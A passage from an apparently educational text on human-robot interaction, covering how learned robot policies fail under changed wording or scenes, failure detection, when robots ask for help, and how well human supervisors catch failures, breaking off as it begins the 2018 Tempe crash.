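Mode confusion can be deadly. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into a mountain, killing 87 people. French investigators thought the pilots had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot was in a mode where the same digits set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute, which is far steeper.

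Designers can reduce mode confusion by giving the machine fewer modes, making the current mode obvious and having the machine announce any mode change it makes itself. The delivery robot could say "returning to charge" and keep its drawer closed. But announcements use up people's attention. If the robot announced every small adjustment to its route, the nurses would soon stop listening and might then miss the change of mode.

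### Common ground and the Atacama rover

People who work together avoid many misunderstandings because they have *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions they share and know they share. The psychologist Herbert Clark developed the idea to explain conversation. If one porter tells another "the usual lift is out", both know which lift is the usual one, and each knows that the other knows. People also keep their common ground up to date by nodding, asking questions or pointing. A robot and a person start with much less common ground and often have few ways to repair it.

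*Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) reports a field study of this problem. The researchers observed a project in which scientists in Pittsburgh used a rover to look for signs of life in Chile's Atacama Desert. The scientists could not see the rover, but sent it plans and received images and measurements in return.

The misunderstandings changed with the rover's level of autonomy. When the rover had little autonomy, the main problem was that the scientists didn't know enough about the site, or what had happened there, to interpret what they received. A scientist looking at a dark photograph, for example, might not know whether the sun had set or the camera had been pointing at the ground. When the rover had more autonomy, the main problem was that the scientists didn't understand its decisions. They might have a clear photograph of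 a rock but not know why the rover had examined that rock and driven past another.

More autonomy therefore changed what the people needed to know, but they still needed common ground with the rover. Better photographs would help with the dark image but wouldn't explain the choice of rock. The scientists would need the rover to report its reasons for that choice, or at least the rule it followed.

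This was an observational study of one project, so it can't show that autonomy alone caused the change. The scientists were also gaining experience with the rover, and people who have learned to read its photographs may turn to other questions. Still, the pattern fits the block-collecting experiment, in which the experimenters varied the autonomy.

### Robots run by learned models

The rover's engineers could at least look up the rules behind its decisions. This is much harder with a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements. Engineers train a VLA on many recorded demonstrations instead of writing its rules. Users have to predict its behaviour by common sense. They would assume, for example, that a robot that can put a carrot on a plate can also put it on a dish.

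That assumption is often wrong. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) tested two VLAs, π0 and π0.5, on simulated household tasks, looking for small changes of wording that altered how often the robot succeeded. π0.5 succeeded every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2 per cent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". In another comparison, "fire up the stove" worked every time and "turn on the stove" only 6 per cent of the time, although most people would consider the second phrase more ordinary. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0's success rate by 19 percentage points and π0.5's by 56. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points.

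Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of phrases for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, so they expected about 21 pairs to differ significantly by chance. But chance cannot explain a difference between 100 and 6 per cent over 50 trials of each phrase. It also cannot explain why 44 per cent of the pairs differed significantly on tasks in the model's final training. On tasks outside that training, only 5 per cent did, about the share expected by chance.

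Simulated results like these may not carry over exactly to real kitchens, but they show that a robot can behave consistently and still be hard for people to predict. It may nearly always succeed with one phrase and nearly always fail with another. Watts and Cui used a language model to derive 10 to 20 rules from the results, such as "keep 'plate', not 'dish'", and to rewrite each instruction by those rules before it reached the robot. On new tasks, this raised π0's success rate by 16 to 27 per cent in relative terms. Someone who had studied thousands of trials could therefore predict some of the robot's failures, but someone instructing it for the first time could not. The rules have limits, since adding the word "purple" to an instruction about an aubergine raised the success rate by 61 points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another.

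Changes to the scene can matter even more than changes to the wording. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs that did well on a standard set of simulated tasks, changing one kind of thing at a time. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for π0 and for OpenVLA-OFT, which has an extra camera on the robot's wrist.

| What the experimenters changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
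| Nothing | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Position or angle of the main camera | 15.8 | 59.7 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 6.6 | 37.2 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 |
| Objects added or moved | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Background | 78.5 | 92.4 |
| Noise in the images | 79.4 | 76.7 |

A person watching would probably notice a change of lighting or background, which did fairly little harm to these two models, but might not notice a knocked camera, which nearly disabled π0.

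Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT seems to cope well with new wording because the scene alone is enough to determine what it does. When they gave it no instruction at all, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, models tended to keep picking up the soup.

This only appears to contradict Watts and Cui's finding that one word can decide whether a robot succeeds. Their explanation is that a VLA's movements depend on language only where its training required this. If every training scene with a soup tin had the same instruction, the model could learn to fetch the soup without using the words. If a scene had several possible tasks, the model needed the words to tell them apart, but it may have learned to respond only to the exact words used in training. A person who assumes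 that the robot follows the meaning of the sentence will therefore sometimes predict wrongly. A high score for robustness to wording may even be a bad sign, because the robot might do the same thing whatever anyone said.

Different tests of sensitivity to language also give conflicting results. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) used two such tests and reported them separately, because a single score would have depended heavily on how the experimenters had altered the instructions. It also found that the models least affected by visual changes were not always the least affected by rewording. Cosmos Policy, for example, ranked second for robustness but fifth for success with paraphrased instructions. A buyer who wants to know how a robot will respond to both its users and its surroundings needs to test the two responses separately.

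Developers can make a robot robust to one kind of change and still leave it sensitive to another. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) has a separate planner that interprets the instruction, so rewording the instruction has no effect on the part that controls the arm. But when the experimenters moved the camera, the model's success rate fell by 78.8 percentage points to 9.8 per cent.

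When a robot controlled by a learned model makes a mistake, people can sometimes see it in the robot's motion. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested Google's robot-control models in video generated by another model, Veo. One control model was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but moved the arm towards a banana. In many of its failures with unfamiliar objects, the arm likewise went to something more familiar. This motion is legible, because anyone watching can see that the arm is heading for the wrong object and might have time to stop it, but nobody could have anticipated it from the instruction.

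### Can people forecast a learned robot's successes?

Small changes to a scene can also make learned policies fail on real robots. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested a robot arm that picked up and placed objects, using a policy that was trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations but was not a VLA. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres reduced the success rate from about 65 per cent to about 10 per cent. A person standing closer to the table than in training made almost no difference. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that people might plausibly have expected the opposite, but they didn't ask anyone to predict the results.

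They also showed that software can make such forecasts. Their program edits photographs of the robot's workspace, for example by adding a person, and measures how different each edited photograph is from familiar ones in the policy's internal representation. It uses this difference to predict the success rate. In more than 500 real trials covering 12 kinds of change, its predictions were wrong by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. This is accurate enough to warn a developer about the table, but the method is little help to a nurse in a corridor, who has no access to the policy's internal representation and no time to edit photographs.

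Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues' *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) examines what ordinary people can forecast about a robot's performance. The researchers recruited 112 people online and excluded 11 who did not complete the study or consistently failed its comprehension checks. Each participant considered 16 kitchen-style tasks that real robots had attempted, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door. Before watching a video of each attempt, participants saw some combination of four kinds of information, or none: an estimate of how often the robot would succeed, an estimate of how it was most likely to fail, and separate records of its successes and failures on a similar task.

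Only the estimated success rate significantly improved people's forecasts of whether the robot would succeed, and those forecasts were still right just 61.9 per cent of the time. The robots succeeded in about 66 per cent of attempts on average, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate.

This comparison is a little unfair to the participants. The experimenters asked them how confident they were that the robot would succeed, rather than asking for a forecast, and counted every answer below "agree", including "neutral", as a prediction of failure. A cautious person who ticked "neutral" for a robot with a 60 per cent success rate would usually have been marked wrong. The study also made forecasting too easy in one respect, because the "estimates" were the measured success rates. A robot attempting a new task would have to estimate its own chances and might get them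 wrong.

A robot's record on similar tasks can also mislead people. In nineteen comments, participants said that the usefulness of such a record depended on how similar the tasks were. This is sensible, but people judge similarity by what tasks mean to them. To most people, switching on a stove and switching on a hot plate are nearly the same task, but π0.5's success with the stove was no guide to how it would do with the hot plate. A record of that success would have made a user wrongly confident about the hot plate.

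Even with an accurate success rate, a user can't tell which attempt will fail, or how. Descriptions of likely failures didn't improve the participants' forecasts, but most participants still found the descriptions useful. Sheidlower and colleagues give the example of a robot putting a vase on a shelf. An owner who knows that the robot may drop the vase can stand ready to catch it.

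## How should a robot handle a situation it cannot manage?

People can't watch every robot all the time, so a robot must be able to notice that something has gone wrong, get to a safe state and call a person. It can also ask for help before it acts. Both approaches are least dependable when conditions differ from those the developers prepared for, which is also when robots fail most.

### Why robots pass tests and fail in use

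A robot that practises with the same shelf, camera position and tin of soup used in its test can score well by relying on patterns that hold only in that setup. Fei and colleagues found signs of this in the VLAs they tested. Adding distracting objects to the scene made little difference to several of the models, but moving the object they had to pick up made them fail much more often. They had apparently learned where the object usually was instead of how to find it. Testers would not detect this problem if they always put the object in the same place.

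Learned models are only one source of failure. In 2005 Jennifer Carlson and Robin Murphy combined ten studies of ground robots in search and rescue and military use, and found that the robots ran for an average of only 6 to 20 hours between failures. The pair separated physical failures, such as a broken track or a lost radio link, from human ones, such as an operator's mistake. In 2018 a review by Shanee Honig and Tal Oron-Gilad distinguished technical failures from interaction failures, which include both human mistakes and a robot's breaches of social norms. The 2005 figures are too old to show how often today's robots break down, but the categories are still useful because the source of a failure usually determines who can fix it.

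| Source of failure | Example in a hospital | Who can probably put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A wheel jams | A technician |
| Software | The robot takes a glass door for open space | The manufacturer |
| Communication | The robot loses its radio link in the lift | The robot itself, by leaving the lift |
| Surroundings | A bed blocks the corridor | Anyone nearby |
| Users | A nurse leaves the robot's drawer open | The nurse, if the robot alerts her |

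### Success rates under changed conditions

The six models in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* each succeeded in 96.5 to 98.1 per cent of trials on standard simulated tasks. On Fei and colleagues' altered versions of these tasks, the models averaged 58 per cent with a moved camera and 60 per cent with changes to the robot itself. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the highest score on the standard tasks and the lowest with a moved camera, 40 per cent. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* lists that model's results as awaiting verification, but the other models' scores also differed from one another far more under changed conditions than on the standard tasks. The standard scores alone would therefore have given a buyer almost no help in choosing a model.

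Results on real robots are much worse. *RoboDojo* (2026) tested ten policies on 18 tasks, such as hanging up mugs and plugging in a charger. The best policy, π0.5, succeeded in 12.8 per cent of its 180 trials. Expert human operators controlling the same kinds of robot arm succeeded every time, so the failures came from the policies rather than the arms. The tasks were hard even in a fixed layout, so changed conditions don't explain all of the failures. The effect of changed conditions is clearer in a separate simulation test, where varying the objects, clutter, lighting and background reduced the best policy's score, which included partial credit, from 22 to 1.6 out of 100.

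In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) took robots to 124 sites, including homes, offices, libraries and factories, in September and October 2026. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Operators at each site used whatever objects they had to make up tasks that the models had not been trained on. No model completed more than 13 per cent of the tasks in any category. Across all the models, the success rate was 31 per cent on tasks that the operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4 per cent on tasks rated 9 or 10.

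The same researchers trained the five VLAs on 100 demonstrations of each of 20 set tasks, recorded with the same robot and in the same place as the tests. π0.5 then succeeded in 93.6 per cent of trials on five tasks with a two-armed robot. These tasks differed from the ones operators had made up, so the gap between 13 and 93.6 per cent doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar conditions alone. Training on site did not always work. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials with a single arm, but the evaluators stopped its drawer test with the two-armed robot after one trial for safety. None of the models completed any of the five tasks set for a humanoid robot.

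Driving along a corridor is easier than handling unfamiliar objects, so a delivery robot like Moxi should fail much less often than these arms. But a hospital that watches a successful demonstration should ask how much the developers prepared the robot for that corridor.

### Detecting a failure

When something goes wrong, a robot has to detect the failure, judge how serious it is, reach a safe state, tell someone, recover if it can, and help its developers learn from the failure. Many learned policies fail at detection. In one of *RoboDojo*'s simulated tasks, a robot had to pass a key from one hand to the other and insert it in a lock. When the handover failed, many of the policies made the insertion movement anyway.

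A programmer could prevent this error by having the robot check that it is holding the key. But nobody can write a check for every failure, so researchers are also developing general failure detectors. These calculate a failure score at each moment of a task and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors measure disagreement between the plans a robot makes from one moment to the next. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on a detector that examines the policy's internal representation of what is happening.

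Developers typically run the robot many times and record the highest failure score in each successful run. They then set the threshold so that a chosen share of these scores, such as about 90 per cent, fall below it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) both use this kind of calibration to limit false alarms. If the developers choose 90 per cent and new runs resemble the calibration runs, a successful run has at most a 10 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm.

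This limit does not cover missed failures, because the threshold was set without using any failed runs. A robot that smoothly and consistently puts a blood sample in the wrong rack might never produce a high score.

Suppose a robot fails at 10 of 100 deliveries. A detector that catches 70 per cent of failures and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of successful deliveries would raise 7 real alarms and 9 false ones. If the developers improve the robot so that it fails at only 10 of 1,000 deliveries, the same detector would still raise 7 real alarms, but 99 false ones. Staff may well start to ignore the alarms, because 93 per cent of them are now false. Developers of a reliable robot therefore need a much lower false-alarm rate, but raising the alarm threshold to get it will usually mean missing more failures.

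Researchers often combine the two kinds of error in a single figure, *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes not mistaken for failures. Both robots above would score 80 per cent, so the figure doesn't show the difference that matters to the staff.

An alarm also has to come in time. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures how far into a task a detector raises its alarm, but warns that speed alone means little, since a detector that raised an alarm at the start of every run would be fast but useless. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers went through recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly went wrong, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. They could then check whether a detector had detected the failure when it began, not just whether it had detected it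 at all. *FailureSpot* also varies its alarm threshold over the course of a task, since a score that is normal while a robot is grasping a cup might be a bad sign while it is carrying one.

Changed conditions can make the detector less reliable, as well as the robot. If someone knocks the camera, successful runs may score higher, causing more false alarms, and failed runs may score lower, causing more misses. The 10 per cent limit no longer applies, because the new runs don't resemble the calibration runs. *SAFECAST* tries to reduce this problem by altering the scenes used to train and calibrate the detector, but this covers only the kinds of changes its developers have thought of.

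### Reaching a safe state

When a robot detects a failure, it has to compare the harm it might do by carrying on with the harm it might do by stopping, and estimate how soon either could happen. A robot that has left a box of tissues behind can finish its round and report the mistake later, but a robot that has lost track of its location needs to act at once.

If a delivery robot loses track of its position in a hospital corridor, stopping is usually safe, because people can walk round it and nothing gets worse while it waits. If the same robot gets lost halfway over a level crossing between hospital buildings, a train may hit it if it stops. It should keep moving slowly until it is off the tracks, perhaps using a simple sensor to follow the edge of the road. If it can't move, it should immediately alert the people who control the trains.

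An emergency stop does not by itself put a robot in a safe state, because the robot may stop on a crossing or in a corridor in front of a fire door. Designers therefore have to decide what the robot should do on each part of its route. Before it enters a crossing, for example, the robot should check its battery, its position and the space on the far side.

The right response also depends on the type of robot. Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report on a workshop, held with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, that considered several inspection robots. An underwater robot with a fault or a low battery returns to the surface, while a firefighting drone with a low battery flies back to its starting point or lands immediately. A robot that inspects the ground beside a railway mainly needs to stay off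 the tracks that trains are using.

The workshop's participants wanted developers to provide evidence that a robot is safe in its fallback modes as well as in normal operation. They also wanted tests to show that the safety system is independent of the AI. If a single learned model controlled both a robot's steering and its stopping, a mistake that sent the robot towards a staircase might also prevent it from stopping. A separate sensor that detects a drop and cuts the power to the wheels would not be affected by that mistake.

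### Telling someone, recovering and learning

A robot in a safe state still has an unfinished task, so it should tell someone who can help, such as a technician if a wheel is jammed or whoever is nearby if a bed is in the way. It should say what has happened, what it is doing now, what it needs and how soon. A nurse can't work out what is wrong from "Error 14", but if the robot says "I'm stuck outside Ward 6 with a blood sample that must reach the laboratory by 3.40", she can decide whether to fetch the sample herself. An apology or explanation may also affect how much she trusts the robot afterwards.

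How a robot should recover from a failure depends on how far it got. Nguyen and colleagues recorded the first step that each failed attempt did not complete. When the task was to close a laptop, a model called MolmoAct2 got the lid nearly shut in 24 of 25 trials but closed it fully in only 7. Another model, G0.5, began to lower the lid in all 25 trials but failed to get it halfway in 24. A gentle push from a person would fix most of MolmoAct2's failures, but a person would have to do nearly all of G0.5's work. Before a robot tries again by itself, it should check how it has left things, and it should stop after a few attempts. Repeatedly pushing a laptop lid that has caught on a pen could break the screen.

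Developers can use records of failures to train the robot for conditions it handled badly. This can work very well when they know what changed. In simulation, moving the cameras to new positions reduced π0.5's success rate by 16 percentage points. The same change reduced the success rate of *VersaCamVLA* (2026), a model designed to cope with different camera positions, by only 0.8 points. Results on real robots are more mixed. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trained a robot to choose similar actions whichever camera view it had. With the camera in a new position, the robot succeeded in all 30 trials of a task with a laptop lid. On a task with a headphone stand, which needed finer alignment, it succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 5 of 30 for a robot trained on several views without this method. Neither approach prepares a robot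 for a change that its developers haven't recognised.

### How a robot can decide to ask for help

A robot can avoid some failures by asking for help before it acts instead of guessing, but asking every time would make it a burden. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask, for robots that use a large language model to plan their next step.

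Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model suggests four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so KnowNo doesn't take these numbers at face value. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets a threshold from the model's performance on past cases:

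1. The developers collect *N* calibration cases for which they know the right option.
2. For each case, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. A high score means that the model gave the right option little confidence.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate, ε, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold, *q*, is the score in position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number.
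4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − *q*.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

With 99 calibration cases and a target error rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.50 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.80 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead.

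The 90th score is the right one because of a simple fact about ordering. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted together. In 90 of those places it is no higher than the 90th smallest old score, which means that the robot keeps the right option. So:

P(the robot keeps the right option) ≥ 1 − ε

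If the person always picks the right option when the robot offers it, and the robot can carry out every step it chooses, the robot will complete at least 90 per cent of tasks.

This holds however poor the language model is, because a robot with a worse model asks for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' kitchen test, PaLM 2 and the weaker GPT-3.5 both reached the planning target of 85 per cent, but the robot needed help in 67 per cent of cases with PaLM 2 and would have needed it in 86 per cent with GPT-3.5.

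### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee is an average, so a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time overall might be right 99 per cent of the time with cups and 60 per cent with medicines. The guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration cases, and with an unlucky set of 99 cases the robot's true success rate could be 85 per cent. Ren and colleagues dealt with this second problem by using 400 cases and a stricter threshold, which made them 99 per cent sure of reaching their target.

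A more serious limitation is that new cases have to resemble the calibration cases. If developers calibrated a robot in an office kitchen and then moved it to a hospital ward, the guarantee would no longer apply, and the robot might be confident about the wrong option and not ask for help. KnowNo handles familiar ambiguities well, such as two bowls when the instruction mentions one, but it isn't guaranteed to recognise a situation unlike any its developers collected.

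The method also covers only the robot's choice of what to do next. In the kitchen test, the robot chose a correct plan 87 per cent of the time but completed the task only 76 per cent, because its arm sometimes failed to carry out the plan. The robot would also need a failure detector.

A robot may also need a lot of help to reach its target success rate. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, which it knew only in part. With a target of 75 per cent, it succeeded in 74 per cent of 50 trials, compared with 38 per cent when it could not ask for help. But it asked for help in 92 per cent of the trials. The experimenters made the task ambiguous on purpose, so a robot with clearer instructions would probably ask less. Still, a user who wanted a robot that could work unattended might not consider this one a success.

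### When is asking worth it?

KnowNo's developers choose an error rate but don't assign a value to a request for help. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) assigned one in an experiment with a simulated robot that collected objects from shop shelves. A person watched and could take over the arm with a joystick. The team gained 3 points when the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 when it failed, gained 1 when it asked for help, and gained nothing when the person interrupted it.

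If the person doesn't interrupt, an attempt with a probability of success *p* is worth 3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) points on average. When *p* is above about 0.71, this is more than the 1 point for asking. The robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time without obstacles and 75 per cent of the time with them. So even with obstacles, trying alone was slightly better than asking, worth 1.25 points on average.

People did interrupt the robot, however, and those with less trust did so more often. Mangalindan and colleagues used data from 33 participants to build a model in which trust is either high or low. They estimated that, when there were obstacles, people with high trust let the robot continue 94 per cent of the time and people with low trust 43 per cent. The expected score for an attempt was therefore about 1.18 points with a trusting supervisor and 0.54 with a distrustful one. The robot could not observe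 trust, so it used what had happened so far to estimate the probability that trust was high. Under the best policy, it asked for help only when there were obstacles and this probability was 0.73 or lower.

The researchers then compared this policy with one that ignored trust and never asked. With 18 new participants, the median score was 84 points for the trust-aware policy and 69 for the other. This is a clear improvement, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from estimating trust. The researchers did not test a robot that asked whenever there were obstacles, regardless of how much the person trusted it. Under the scoring rules, such a robot would have averaged about 76 points.

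The policy also has a drawback. The robot took the risk with obstacles only when the person trusted it, although its chance of success was 75 per cent either way. The scoring made this reasonable, but if a failure could injure someone, a person's trust would be a poor reason for the robot not to ask.

### When the person is slow, wrong or absent

In both of these studies, asking for help nearly always worked. Ren and colleagues assumed that the person would answer correctly. In Mangalindan and colleagues' experiment, the person was already watching and took over after every request. The researchers also excluded the data from 6 of their 39 participants, for reasons such as not paying attention and constantly checking their phones. This was sensible for building their model, but a robot in a hospital would still have to work with inattentive supervisors.

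A request for help moves part of the risk of failure from the robot to a person. Suppose a robot using KnowNo keeps the right option on 90 of 100 errands and asks for help on 60 of them. If the person answers 6 of those requests wrongly, the robot may complete only 84 errands. The calibration would still be correct, but the hospital would not get the 90 per cent success rate it expected. A correct answer can also come too late, as when a technician takes half an hour to reply and the blood sample spoils. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report from a series of American workshops, warned that coordination between a machine and its operator can introduce new failures. A supervisor who has been watching other robots may not know enough about this one's situation to answer well. Many robots may also ask at once, as a fleet of robotaxis might in a power cut.

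Designers therefore have to decide what a robot will do if nobody replies. It could ask a second person after two minutes, return a sample to the ward after ten, and always wait somewhere that doesn't block a door. A late reply may do harm if the situation has changed, so the robot should check that the reply still applies before acting on it. Hospitals should also test requests for help at night and during emergencies, when staff are busiest, and count unanswered requests as system failures. On the railway crossing, there may be no time for anyone to reply, so a robot that might need help has to ask before it reaches the tracks.

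## Can a human supervisor catch a robot's failures?

A person can usually deal with a robot's failure if the robot raises an alarm and nothing bad will happen for several minutes. People are much worse at noticing, without an alarm, when a robot that nearly always works goes wrong. As robots improve, watching for these unannounced failures becomes a larger part of the supervisor's job.

### The ironies of automation

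The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She pointed out that designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those same operators to do whatever the designers couldn't automate, which may include the hardest parts of the job.

Suppose a technician supervises a hospital's delivery robots from a control room. On most days nothing goes wrong, so it is hard for her to pay attention. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making the technician keep a log wouldn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the robots instead, but then someone has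 to notice if the alarm stops working.

A supervisor's skills also decline without practice. Bainbridge described how experienced plant operators change a process smoothly with a few actions, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct themselves. A technician who once steered robots every day but now does so twice a year may become inexperienced again. If the robot swerves when she takes over, she may not be able to tell whether it has a fault or she has pushed the joystick too far. Supervisors who start after the work is automated may never have learned to do it by hand, as the first supervisors often had.

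Even a skilled technician needs to know what has been happening before taking over. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly can't do this. She has the least information and practice just when the robot is behaving abnormally and she most needs them.

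Researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop* problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules. They measured people's *situation awareness*, which is their knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness went together with slower decisions. People lost less awareness when they kept more control over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working out information to passively receiving it. A technician has to think about which lift is out of service when she plans a robot's route herself, but not when a good route appears on her screen.

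A supervisor can't check every decision a robot makes as it happens, because engineers often install a computer to decide faster than a person can, or to take more into account. Bainbridge concluded that a supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. People may also check less when a machine expresses high confidence. In an experiment reported in *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994), participants looked at less information when an automated decision maker did so, and were more likely to accept its wrong decisions. This could be a particular problem with robots that rely on overconfident language models.

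### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. One system counted as more automated than another if it did more at the same stage or took over a later one. For example, a delivery robot that chooses its own detour is more automated than one that only shows the technician which corridors are blocked.

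Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and again by results. They compared the two rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is +1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
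| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but also to reduce situation awareness and make people perform worse after a failure. Researchers have called this the *lumberjack effect*, because the taller a tree is, the farther it falls. One of the clearest examples came from an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues with a simulated robotic arm. The more automated versions of the system improved routine performance and lowered workload, but also lowered situation awareness.

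The evidence for better routine performance is strong, but the evidence for the other effects is weaker. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the situation awareness result barely reached it. The researchers tested only for effects in the direction they expected, which makes significance easier to reach. Results differed between experiments, and in two of them more automation increased workload. Tau measures how consistently results move in one direction, not how far they move, so a hospital couldn't use it to estimate whether its technician would respond two seconds later or two minutes later.

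The effect seemed to be greatest when automation began to choose actions instead of only providing information. In experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues looked for this pattern after seeing their main results, and only six experiments made the comparison, so it needs further testing. If the pattern holds, a technician who chooses each detour herself will be better prepared when the robot's route planner fails, but she will also have to spend time on every blocked corridor.

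Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the lumberjack effect in expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation and its measures were unsuitable for testing the effect. Responding to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone could use experimental data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system.

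This doubt applies to their own experiment too. If complex workplaces are that unpredictable, not finding the effect in a nuclear simulator is weak evidence about whether it would appear in a hospital. Failing to find an effect also doesn't show that there is none. At present it is reasonable to expect the lumberjack effect in people with little training, but how far it applies to experts is uncertain.

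Studies of partly automated driving, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching, also disagree. According to *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the automation was on, but others did not.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

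A hospital saves more on staff if one technician can look after several robots. The number she can manage depends on two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work before it needs her attention. *Interaction time* is how long she then spends on it, including the time she needs to understand the problem. A simple estimate of fan-out is:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1 = 10. The technician helps the first robot for a minute and then spends a minute on each of the other nine. By then, the first robot needs her again. The "+ 1" is the robot she is helping while the others work.

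Suppose three of the ten robots need help at the same moment. The supervisor helps the first immediately, the second waits one minute and the third waits two. The formula's averages of 9 minutes of work and 1 minute of help may still be correct, but it wrongly assumed that requests would arrive one at a time, evenly spaced.

Real requests are rarely so regular. If both times vary randomly around their averages, as in a standard queueing model with exponentially distributed times, each of the ten robots will wait about 2 minutes on average before the technician starts to help. With only five robots, the average wait falls to about half a minute, but she will be idle about half the time. A hospital that needs fast answers therefore has to pay for some idle time. How fast the answers need to be depends on the robots' work. A two-minute wait hardly matters for a robot carrying toiletries, but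 it could be disastrous for one stopped on a railway crossing.

Fan-out also depends on how well the technician understands each robot's situation. If she needs 2 extra minutes to work out what has happened, interaction time rises to 3 minutes and fan-out falls to 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4. The estimate also works only if the robots can detect when they need help. A robot that delivers a sample to the wrong ward without detecting the mistake never joins the queue, so the technician would have to notice it while helping the others. Commercial robotaxi fleets that use remote assistance face the same problems on a larger scale.

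### The Tempe crash

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, and its only occupant was an operator whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data and video.

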